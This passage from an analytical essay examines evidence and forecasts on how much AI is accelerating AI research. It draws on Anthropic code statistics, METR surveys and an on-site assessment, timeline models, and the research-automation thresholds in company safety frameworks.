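Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does a few of them, since bottlenecks "can defeat the power of genius". An infinitely capable AI that did a quarter of the tasks humans now do would speed up progress fourfold at most. An AI that did 80% of them, and was only ten times as productive as today's research machines, would speed it up almost tenfold. This supports the view that AI can matter a great deal before it matches the best researchers, provided it is competent at nearly everything.

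But the last column shows how top researchers could still hold progress back. If the remaining tasks are ones that only a company's best people do well, staff freed from other work cannot help with them. Jones excludes this possibility by assuming that all human researchers are equally productive at every task.

The numbers are also very sensitive to θ. Jones takes the value of −1 from a study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, which estimated it from differences between the people on a team rather than between people and machines. AI Futures uses −0.155 for a similar parameter, which governs how well coding labour can replace chips. With that value, the speed-up would rise from 2.25 to about 20. Jones expects the effect to vary by field. He thinks gains could be enormous in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, but modest in drug development,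 where much of it is experiment. AI research lies somewhere between them, since its experiments run on computers but use a great many.

### Whether good ideas follow a pattern

Whether better judgment can reduce the number of experiments needed depends on how predictable their results are. In the draft essay *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, Cunningham imagines every possible design as a location and its performance as the height of the ground there. A researcher learns the height at a location only by testing that design.

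In a random landscape, the result at one location gives no information about any other. Cunningham gives the example of discovering new species, which theory cannot replace. In such a landscape, the best researcher would do no better than a median one who keeps a list of what people have already tried. Only the number of tests matters, so the supply of chips would limit an AI of any ability.

In a rugged landscape, similar designs perform similarly, but the performance of very different designs is unrelated. The best guess about a new design comes from the most similar ones already tested, and the calculation is fairly simple, so a competent AI could do it about as well as a brilliant one. Tuning the settings of a training run is often like this, and agents have found many of their gains there. Cunningham and Shetty suspect that agents are good at improving a design through small changes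 but worse at finding a better design that is very different.

In a regular landscape, a hidden pattern connects distant places, and someone who works it out can predict results that nobody has tested. Cunningham classes protein folding as a regular landscape. More intelligent researchers need fewer experiments in such a landscape, and a large gap in taste between researchers would have a large effect on progress.

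AI research seems to contain all three kinds of landscape. The Chinchilla rule is an example of the regular kind, because it lets a company use small training runs to decide how to divide the budget of a much larger one. But the combined effect of several changes to a model is often hard to predict. Cunningham and Shetty suggest that agents mostly can't improve pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, because testing whether a change works at scale is expensive. They expect agents to do better at improving prompts and the software around a finished model, where each test is cheap. A company with median-level AI might therefore improve how it uses its existing models long before it gets much faster at finding better ways to train new ones.

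## Measurements inside AI companies

Anthropic's staff now leave most of the coding to AI but still choose the direction of research. Automating the coding should change the company's pace only a little if progress depends mainly on the judgment of the best people, but the company should already be speeding up if progress depends on the amount of competent labour.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reports that by May 2026 its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its shared codebase, up from a few per cent before it released the coding tool Claude Code in February 2025. The amount of code merged per engineer per day was flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose to 2.5 times that level in late 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and eight times in the second.

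Anthropic warns that the last figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the number of lines and not their quality. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. Some of the extra code is for work that nobody would have done otherwise. For example, in April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic would have been very unlikely to pay someone to spend that long on it.

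The eightfold rise is an average over everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months, so it may describe few of them well. The average would be the same if 90% of contributors had doubled their output and the other 10% had raised theirs 62-fold.

### From code to research

Thomas Kwa, whose simpler forecasting model treats coding and taste as one skill, worked out how much research an eightfold rise in code might represent. He started with a standard formula from economics:

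research output = C^α × N^(1 − α)

Kwa assumed that AI helps researchers only with code and leaves the amount of their other work unchanged. If the amount of code then rises by a factor of M, research output rises by a factor of M^α, where α is the share of working time that went to coding before AI. Most people he asked thought that this share was about half, so an eightfold increase in code would raise research output by a factor of about 2.8.

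The formula assumes that code can replace other work to a moderate degree. Kwa tried a more general version, in which a parameter σ sets how easily code can replace other work. The answer barely changed, because researchers shift their time in response. When σ is low, they spend the hours they save on other tasks, so only an enormous coding speed-up could have produced eight times the code. When σ is high, they spend more time coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough.

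| σ | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

If the two kinds of work could not replace each other at all, even instantaneous coding would only have doubled the amount of code, since researchers would have had at most twice as much time for everything else. An eightfold rise seems to rule that out. One of Kwa's readers suggested instead that researchers are producing code they do not need.

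The starting share of coding, α, matters far more than σ. The gain is 1.9 times with α at 0.3 and 4.3 times with α at 0.7. The quality of the code matters too. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.8 times as wordy as before, the real increase in code is 4.4 times and the research gain falls to 2.1 times. A colleague of Kwa's thought AI might be 1.5 times as wordy and about half of the remaining code might be nearly worthless, which would reduce the gain to 1.6 times. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5 times.

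A gain of 2.5 in this sense means that researchers get through all their work 2.5 times as fast but have no more chips for their experiments. Greenblatt has suggested raising the labour gain to the power 0.55 to allow for this, which gives a speed-up of about 1.7 for research as a whole. To double the speed of research, labour would have to become 3.5 times as productive.

Anthropic's estimate in April was much more cautious. Its staff had reported a fourfold gain, and the company thought doubling its overall progress would take about ten times that, or roughly a 40-fold gain. Overall progress includes growth in training compute, which makes it harder to double. But if training compute accounts for half of progress, doubling the total means tripling software progress, which requires about a sevenfold gain in labour under Greenblatt's formula. Anthropic has not published the calculation behind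 the 40-fold figure.

### Speed and value

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 87 software engineers, about how much AI helps them. The median respondent said that AI made tasks three times as fast. When METR asked instead how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers to three versions of the question ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

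The two measures differ because AI changes which tasks people take on. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive data display in an hour instead of a week, but without AI they would probably have skipped the task and lost little. In its questions about value, METR tried to exclude such speedups by asking, for example, how many months people would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's.

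Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR had reasons to doubt the size of these gains. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. Its own employees, who knew of its earlier findings that people overrate AI's help, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public results from only two of them and was confident that both had overstated the value of their work.

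In the early-2025 experiment, open-source developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Models are much better now, but people may still be poor judges of how much the models help them.

Anthropic's estimate of a fourfold gain came from a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, who estimated how much more they produced with the unreleased Mythos Preview than with no AI. The company suspected that the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had similar doubts about an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February risk report, and criticised its sample size and framing. If Anthropic's staff were thinking of speed, and the ratio of value to speed was the same as in METR's survey, the fourfold gain would fall to between 1.9 and 2.7. Kwa's central estimate, which he based only on the code, is also in that range.

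### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In the autumn METR tried to measure the output of Anthropic's research, rather than the inputs that surveys and code counts measure, and had far more access than outsiders usually get. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the assessment and estimates that METR's work inside the company took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff between August 12 and October 29. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models.

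Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as three times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the team was not unanimous.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and according to Brinsa, METR found that most of them fitted the data about equally well.

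When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says the gap may exist because the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which would make any later recovery look larger.

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, although *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, had predicted faster progress in 2026 partly because companies would train on much more compute. METR also thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher at Anthropic said hiring was probably the biggest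 factor in the speed-up, and the staff disagreed about how much was due to AI.

Outsiders cannot check most of these measurements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers speed up. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities.

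METR relies on donations and takes no fees from the companies it assesses, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). But it depends on those companies for access, and it acknowledged that it could lose some by criticising the redactions. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

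Brinsa objected that the public received a verdict without the evidence. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, listed most of these limits but still thought the central finding significant. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was mainly surprised that others were surprised. He noted that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

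### From the overall pace to a progress multiplier

METR's doubling cannot be used directly as a progress multiplier, because AI caused only part of the acceleration and the overall pace includes growth in training compute, which did not speed up.

Suppose that training compute supplied half of the earlier pace, as Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate, and that AI caused 80% of the increase in pace. Suppose also that scores on the index rise in step with the logarithm of effective compute. If the earlier pace was 1 and the new one is 1.9, compute still contributes 0.5 and software now contributes 1.4. Without AI, the pace would have been 1.18, with software contributing 0.68. The progress multiplier is therefore about 2.1 (1.4 ÷ 0.68). The table repeats the calculation for METR's other estimates and for a case in which AI caused only half of the increase.

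| Overall pace compared with the earlier period | Progress multiplier if AI caused 80% of the increase | Progress multiplier if AI caused 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest alternative) | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 2.9 (highest alternative) | 2.7 | 1.7 |

The true multipliers are probably a little higher, because AI already gave some help in the earlier period.

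Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. She reasons that if AI doubles the overall pace through software alone, software progress has to be perhaps two to three times as fast. In her simple model, labour and experiment compute contribute about equally to software progress, so the gain in labour has to be the square of that, or four to nine times. Because faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, she thinks the gain may have to be about tenfold after several months at the new pace.

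In October, Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to her own estimate. But the staff voted by adding emoji to a message, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

The numbers also fit a much more pessimistic view of how much labour contributes to progress. If it takes a 40-fold gain in labour to double overall progress, as Anthropic thought in April, a 12-fold gain raises the pace about 1.6 times. METR's central figures imply almost exactly that contribution from AI (1.9 ÷ 1.18). The same figures could therefore mean that researchers are working several times faster and their labour matters a good deal, or that they are working even faster and it matters much less.

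### A doubling with people still in charge

Anthropic said in June that Claude still lagged far behind people in choosing goals. In the autumn, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers described "signs of life". If the pace roughly doubled despite these limits, AI does not need to match the best researchers to have a large effect.

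The AI Futures Model gives a similar result. In the earlier calculation, a tenfold gain in effective coding speed multiplied research effort by 2.1 when people supplied all the taste. This matches the central estimate in the table above, though partly by luck, because the model's ceiling on gains from coding is very uncertain. AI with median-level taste would add much too little for METR's measurements to detect, while AI with top-level taste would more than triple the figure. On this model, Anthropic has received roughly the expected benefit from fast engineering, but most of the benefit from AI that matches its best researchers is still to come.

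The inference is weaker than it looks, partly because the index measures performance on benchmarks, which consist of tasks with clear answers. A company can improve a model's scores on such tasks by building more practice tasks of the same kind and grading them automatically, and much of that work is engineering. Progress on open-ended work may depend more on taste and could have sped up much less. METR considers the link between its estimate and broader ability uncertain, and scores on many of Anthropic's benchmarks are close to the maximum.

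People may also direct less of the work than the description suggests. Claude's success rate on Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks, as judged by another copy of Claude, reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, an engineer gave Claude little more than access to a cluster where tens of thousands of training jobs were crashing. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the cause and confirmed a fix in about two hours. At each step it had to choose what to test next, which takes a little taste.

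AI can also reduce the need for taste, because a researcher who can test ten ideas has less need to guess which one is best. According to one Anthropic researcher, whose account Brinsa reports, writing the code for a single idea could once take two days, so staff left some experiments undone, but with AI's help they now try far more ideas. This works only while there are enough chips for the extra experiments, so it probably helps most with small ones.

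### Who gains most

The doubling happened at a company that still had all its best researchers. Cotra compares a tenfold gain in labour to a bubble in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day outside. The bubble includes the best researchers, so the company would also get ten times as much of their judgment. The result might be very different at a company with the same AI but only median researchers.

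AI might help the best researchers most. If researchers' output is lognormal with s = 0.42, the top tenth produce 19% of the total, and the company could double its output by making them 6.3 times as productive, even if no one else improved. If s is 1, the top tenth produce 39%, and making them 3.6 times as productive would be enough. An AI that mainly helps top researchers would make them more important to the company, at least until it could replace them.

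The published figures cannot confirm this or rule it out, because none of them separates senior staff from junior. METR's survey found larger reported gains among people who used AI more, had more experience with it or worked at start-ups, but it did not compare strong researchers with weaker ones. METR recommends that companies put the survey's questions to managers, who see the work of many people and have less reason to overstate the gains. To find out whether stronger researchers gain more, a company could also ask these managers to rank their staff, then compare the gains of the top-ranked staff with those of staff in the middle.

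### A step or a new pace

In April the evidence for acceleration came largely from Mythos Preview. When Anthropic assumed that the trend had changed with Claude Opus 4.5, it found that its models' scores on the index had gone from rising 15.5 points a year to rising 28.8, a factor of 1.9. When it assumed the change came one model later, with Opus 4.6, the factor was 4.3. But Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, scored in line with the old trend.

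Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research and interviewed the people involved to confirm that AI had given them no significant help. Anthropic would not say what the researchers had found. Its account is some of the best evidence that progress depends on unusual ideas, since the largest jump in the data apparently owed little to AI. It does not show how many people were responsible for the gains, or whether others would soon have had the same ideas.

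The scores of newer internal models make it less plausible that Mythos was a one-off jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old rate. Adding the most recent of these models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could still argue for a one-off jump, so the case for a lasting change depends heavily on models that the public cannot test.

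Progress that has sped up for a year could still slow down. In a July note on the economics of self-improvement, METR (2026) listed ways an acceleration might end, including shortages of data, training compute and compute for experiments. It did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them. In the autumn, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.

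The apple-picking model could also produce a year like this one. If new AI models arrive every few months, a series of one-time head starts would look much like a steady doubling. The difference would show only if new AI models stopped reaching further than earlier ones, or if the company paused its releases and kept using the same AI model for research.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

There is much less evidence from other leading companies. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's trend in pretraining loss since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026) responded on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with the same kind of curve for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. Loss has fallen over time at both companies.

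These curves are a poor check on METR's result. They leave out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Much of the recent improvement on well-specified tasks could come from that stage. The curves also can't separate AI's contribution from those of people and additional chips.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported in 2026 that AI generates half of Google's new code. The effect on research depends on whether engineers still write as much code by hand as before. If they do, Google produces twice as much code, and Kwa's formula gives a research gain of 1.4 times. If they write half as much by hand, the total has not changed, and Google has gained only the time its engineers saved.

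## How the answer changes forecasts

METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled surprised most forecasters, and several have since moved their dates forward by years. Some of those dates depend heavily on how much better the best researchers are than the median, and others hardly do.

### What the gap between researchers changes

The date of an automated coder depends mainly on how fast AI's coding improves. For one method in the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, Kokotajlo estimated in August that AI made coding twice as fast, that the gain (the speedup minus 1) doubled every five months, and that AI could replace the coding staff once coding was 20 times as fast. Growing the gain from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028. This calculation does not use the spread of research talent. The spread has little effect in the full AI Futures Model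 either, because it hardly changes the value of AI with median taste.

Kwa reaches the same conclusion in notes on the model's sensitivity analysis. The forecast date for the automated coder depends most on assumptions about the time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of human work, that AI can complete at a given success rate. According to METR, changing one assumption, whether successive doublings of the time horizon get faster, can move the date from 2028 to 2049.

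In December 2025, the model's middle simulation took five years to get from automated coder to superintelligence. That time depends most on how quickly AI's research taste improves on the human scale. Several other inputs could lengthen it to more than six and a half years, including the ratio of the best researcher's taste to the median researcher's. A low ratio slows this stage because each improvement in AI then adds less to the next.

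A wide gap between the best and median researchers could make AI reach the best human level sooner or later, depending on how AI's research taste improves. In the AI Futures Model, where each doubling of effective compute moves AI up by a fixed number of standard deviations, a wide gap makes this happen sooner. If each doubling instead improves taste by a fixed 19%, matching a star who is 22 times as good as the median takes 18 doublings rather than 7.6.

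The table compares the two rules in a case where AI starts with median taste and automated coding has tripled a company's rate of experimental work. The figures are based on the assumption that 7.6 doublings would have taken two years without AI, with half of those doublings coming from software. They account for improvements getting harder to find, but not for the time needed to train each new model.

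| Best researcher's taste (median = 1) | Effect of each doubling | Time to match the best researcher | Research effort on arrival (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 | Same under both rules | 11 months | 10 |
| 22 | Fixed number of standard deviations | 7 months | 39 |
| 22 | Fixed 19% gain in taste | 26 months | 39 |

Nobody has measured which rule is more accurate, so even a perfect measurement of the gap between researchers would not be enough to determine when AI will match the best of them. The gap's effect on the speed of progress after that point is clearer because it is the same under either rule.

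### Dates and revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. The team considered that the most likely year, but their medians were later. *Introducing AI 2027*, an essay published with the scenario, gives Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion as 2028 and suggests reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast case.

With Lifland's median settings, the AI Futures Model of December 2025 moved the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. AI Futures attributes about two of those five years, the largest share, to a lower estimate of how much AI helps before it can replace all the coders. Slower expected growth in chips and staff, the inclusion of experiment compute, and new estimates of coding progress added about a year each.

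The forecasters then moved the automated coder forward twice in eight months.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Smaller effect from partial automation |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster progress in coding |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods based on coding speed-up and revenue |

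*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explained the April change. Kokotajlo now thought that the time horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed him enough that he lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder needed, from three years of human work to one. At the same time, the AI Futures Project brought forward by about a year and a half its median dates for AI that matches top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. None of these changes came from new evidence about how much researchers differ in productivity.

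The medians also hide enormous uncertainty. Lifland's 80% range in August ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

Kwa's simpler model, which METR published in February 2026, treats taste and engineering as one skill. Its median date for AI to automate more than 99% of AI research was in 2032, close to the date Lifland then gave for the automated coder. By 2035, most of its simulations produced 300 to 3,000 times as much research output. The date depended most on how fast improvements get harder to find and how quickly automation increases as AI improves.

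So leaving out taste made little difference to when automation arrived. This only modestly supports the claim that the date doesn't depend on taste, because Kwa based the model on AI Futures' model and the two share many guesses. Kwa expected any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalled or people deliberately slowed it.

### What forecasters expected for 2026

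*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates from METR's central figures that AI has sped up overall progress by a factor of about 1.7. The group's August forecasts put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's model settings, the most aggressive of the three.

Others had also expected much less. Greenblatt forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, and Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. Anthropic came closer in its September report on Claude Opus 5.5, which estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, but by then Anthropic could already observe the effect.

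AI 2027 did better on this measure than the forecasts that replaced it. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable quantities were progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate later raised to 75%. One reader pointed out that, by the forecasters' own estimate, AI's boost to research was only 17% of what they had predicted. But by November, the boost was five months ahead of the scenario, according to METR's figures.

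How far Greenblatt's forecast missed depends on METR's estimate. If the overall pace rose by a factor of only 1.3, the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be a factor of about 1.2 and the forecast would have been right.

METR's central estimate also fits poorly with Kwa's model, which assumed AI could do 25% to 50% of research tasks in January 2026. In the middle of the model's assumed ranges, a 2.1-fold speed-up in software progress requires a 33-fold increase in effective labour, so AI would have to be doing 97% of the tasks by October. Even under the assumptions most favourable to labour, it would have to be doing 88%. Since people still did much of the most important work at Anthropic, either labour matters more than the model allows or something other than AI labour caused part of the speed-up.

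### Better AI or a larger effect

Forecasters could have missed the acceleration because AI improved faster than they expected, or because AI of a given ability helped research more than they expected. Only the second would be evidence that automation has a large effect well before AI matches the best researchers.

AI improved faster than expected. In January, Cotra forecast that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. In March, Cotra reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 66. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public also underestimated AI progress over 18 months.

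But faster improvement probably doesn't explain the whole miss. By August, the AI Futures forecasters had already accounted for the year's stronger models, and they still gave a speed-up of 1.7 by November almost no chance. Anthropic's unreleased models may have been better than they assumed. Lifland and colleagues also infer that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has recently multiplied AI's help with research by a larger factor than before. Amdahl's law would predict this as AI takes over the last parts of coding. But they rely on METR's estimate for this inference, and they could not reach a firm conclusion about why their model was wrong.

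A third possible explanation, largely unrelated to the other two, is that experiment compute grew faster than usual. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR did not rule this out. In Greenblatt's model, doubling the growth rate of experiment compute would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic very likely did increase experiment compute, because more productive researchers can make better use of chips.

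Tadepalli also doubts that AI has made Anthropic's researchers several times faster. If it had made each of them seven times faster, the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. The median OpenAI researcher said they would give up only 40% of headcount, or 30% of the team's compute, to keep using the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a labour gain of about 1.3 times and a gain in overall progress of 10–12%. But these answers describe OpenAI rather than Anthropic, and they leave out the gains from AI up to GPT-5.2, which was already helping with research.

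On balance, the miss is moderate evidence that AI has a large effect before it reaches top-level taste. It counts strongly against the view that AI has almost no effect until then, unless experiment compute explains most of the acceleration. It is very weak evidence about how much better the best researchers are, because a company could get a large gain from automated coding and still get a much larger one from top-level taste.

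### The November forecasts

Five days after METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. In August, Lifland's median forecast for the automated coder, an easier milestone, had been January 2030.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
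| Recent growth in AI's research taste continues in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| AI's help per point on the capabilities index keeps growing faster | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's shares of tasks at each level of automation keep changing at the same rate | Late 2027 |
| Staff estimates of AI's help keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker support for the forecasts than it looks. Most use METR's estimate or Anthropic's internal data. If experiment compute caused much of the speed-up, several of the forecast dates would move later together.

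The earliest date also depends on an assumption about taste. In the typical run that matches METR's estimate, AI already had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026. This result comes from how the forecasters selected runs. They kept only those in which progress sped up enough, and taste tended to improve early in those runs. Nobody observed that level of taste. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the model's dates moved later.

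Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Tadepalli objects that METR measured progress in AI research but not the step from there to other kinds of work, which may require data that companies can't collect quickly. He also points out that Google DeepMind has nearly caught up with its rivals' public models even though its reported research automation looks less advanced than Anthropic's.

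All these dates assume that companies go as fast as they can. That is no longer certain, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry in September to slow down, as Chan and Huamani reported.

### Two paths through 2027 and 2028

The strictest version of the view that only top-level AI matters predicted no doubling in 2026. A weaker version is still plausible. Automated coding may have given companies a single large gain that the chip shortage will soon limit, and the next large gain may come only when AI chooses experiments better than a company's best people.

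The table compares this path with a gradual one, on which more labour keeps speeding up research. On the gradual path, the extra speed from AI starts at 0.7 in November 2026 and doubles every six months. On this path, coding can never make software progress more than three times as fast. These numbers are illustrative.

| | Gradual acceleration | Plateau, then a sharp rise |
|---|---|---|
| What limits progress | The amount of competent labour, which AI keeps increasing | Chips, and the judgment of the people who allocate them |
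| Overall pace in May 2027 (without AI = 1) | 2.4 | At most 2 |
| Overall pace in November 2027 | 3.8 | At most 2, unless AI has matched the best researchers |
| When AI matches the best researchers | A further gain, with no sudden break | The pace jumps to about 6, or 20 if the best researcher is 22 times as good as the median |
| Speed-up before that point | Large, and growing for a year or more | Modest and steady |

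If AI had median taste in September 2026, the times calculated earlier would put the sharp rise between April 2027 and November 2028. If its taste was still well below the median, the rise would come later.

The gradual path fits 2026 slightly better. If AI's contribution to the pace grew from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November, the extra speed more than tripled in six months, with no sign of levelling off. But a company approaching full automation of its coding would see the same growth just before a plateau. Next May, the two paths would give paces of 2 and 2.4, which are too close to distinguish with an estimate as uncertain as METR's. By November 2027 they would differ by a factor of nearly two, which a similar assessment might detect.

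## How the answer changes monitoring

Outsiders may not be able to tell gradual acceleration from a plateau until November 2027. Before then, AI companies must decide when to tighten their security and let other people check their work. The leading companies have published safety frameworks, which pair thresholds of AI ability with precautions. Each framework has thresholds for automating AI research, and how much warning they give depends on how unequal researchers' contributions are.

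### What the thresholds measure

Some thresholds name a kind of human worker whom AI must be able to replace. Others measure how fast AI is improving.

| Framework | Human level named | Pace of progress named |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Entry-level researcher | Dramatic acceleration |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | All its research scientists and engineers | Twice the earlier rate, observed or expected |
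| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" level | A mid-career research engineer to assist every researcher | None |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" level | A superhuman research scientist | A generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Any Google team that works on improving AI | Substantially faster than in the past |

In its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI instead considered whether a model could do AI research by itself, for example by finding and confirming a way to halve the computing power needed. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of substantial acceleration, but the September version dropped the number.

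Anthropic has changed its threshold several times (Anthropic, 2026). In October 2024 it added a threshold for AI that could significantly advance AI development, and in March 2025 it split this into the two levels in the table. In February 2026 it completely rewrote the policy, which now referred to AI that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier teams, for example by fitting two years of progress into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the rate at which AI's overall capabilities improve.

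The two readings differ greatly. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling labour makes research about 1.5 times as fast (2^0.55). If half of overall progress comes from chips, the overall pace rises by only about 23%.

Under the July wording, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubled rate of progress, provided that automation plausibly explains much of the doubling and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it sustained over at least three model generations before AI contributed much. The second comparison keeps an ordinary recovery from a slow period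 from looking like a large acceleration.

In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double that rate of progress, it would grow 81-fold in a year. If computing power still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, so software progress would have to be three times as fast as normal.

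The July version also settled how to treat AI help that only offsets a slowdown. Suppose chips become harder to get, which would have halved the pace of progress, but AI's help keeps it steady. AI has then doubled the pace relative to what it would have been, yet Anthropic would not count the threshold as met, because the slowdown might continue to cancel out the acceleration. According to the policy's change log, the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

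### Too early or too late

A threshold tied to entry-level work can trigger an alarm when AI would add little to research. Suppose an AI matches the researcher at the 25th percentile of a company's staff in both coding and taste. The people it could replace produce 14% of the company's output if s is 0.42, and only 5% if s is 1. If chips are scarce, running more copies doesn't help much, and the AI's judgment would raise the staff's average taste by only 3% or 4%.

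The same threshold can also miss an acceleration, because an AI must be able to do a newcomer's whole job to meet it. An AI that codes many times faster than a human but can't complete a vague, week-long project would fall below the threshold, but could still speed up the company a great deal.

Thresholds tied to the best researchers have the opposite problem and can trigger too late. On the gradual path described earlier, a company would make about two and a half years' worth of progress in the twelve months to November 2027 without any AI that matched its best people. A framework with a superhuman research scientist as its threshold would have required no action during that time. Waiting is less dangerous if contributions are very unequal and chips are scarce, because progress then speeds up only modestly before AI reaches that level.

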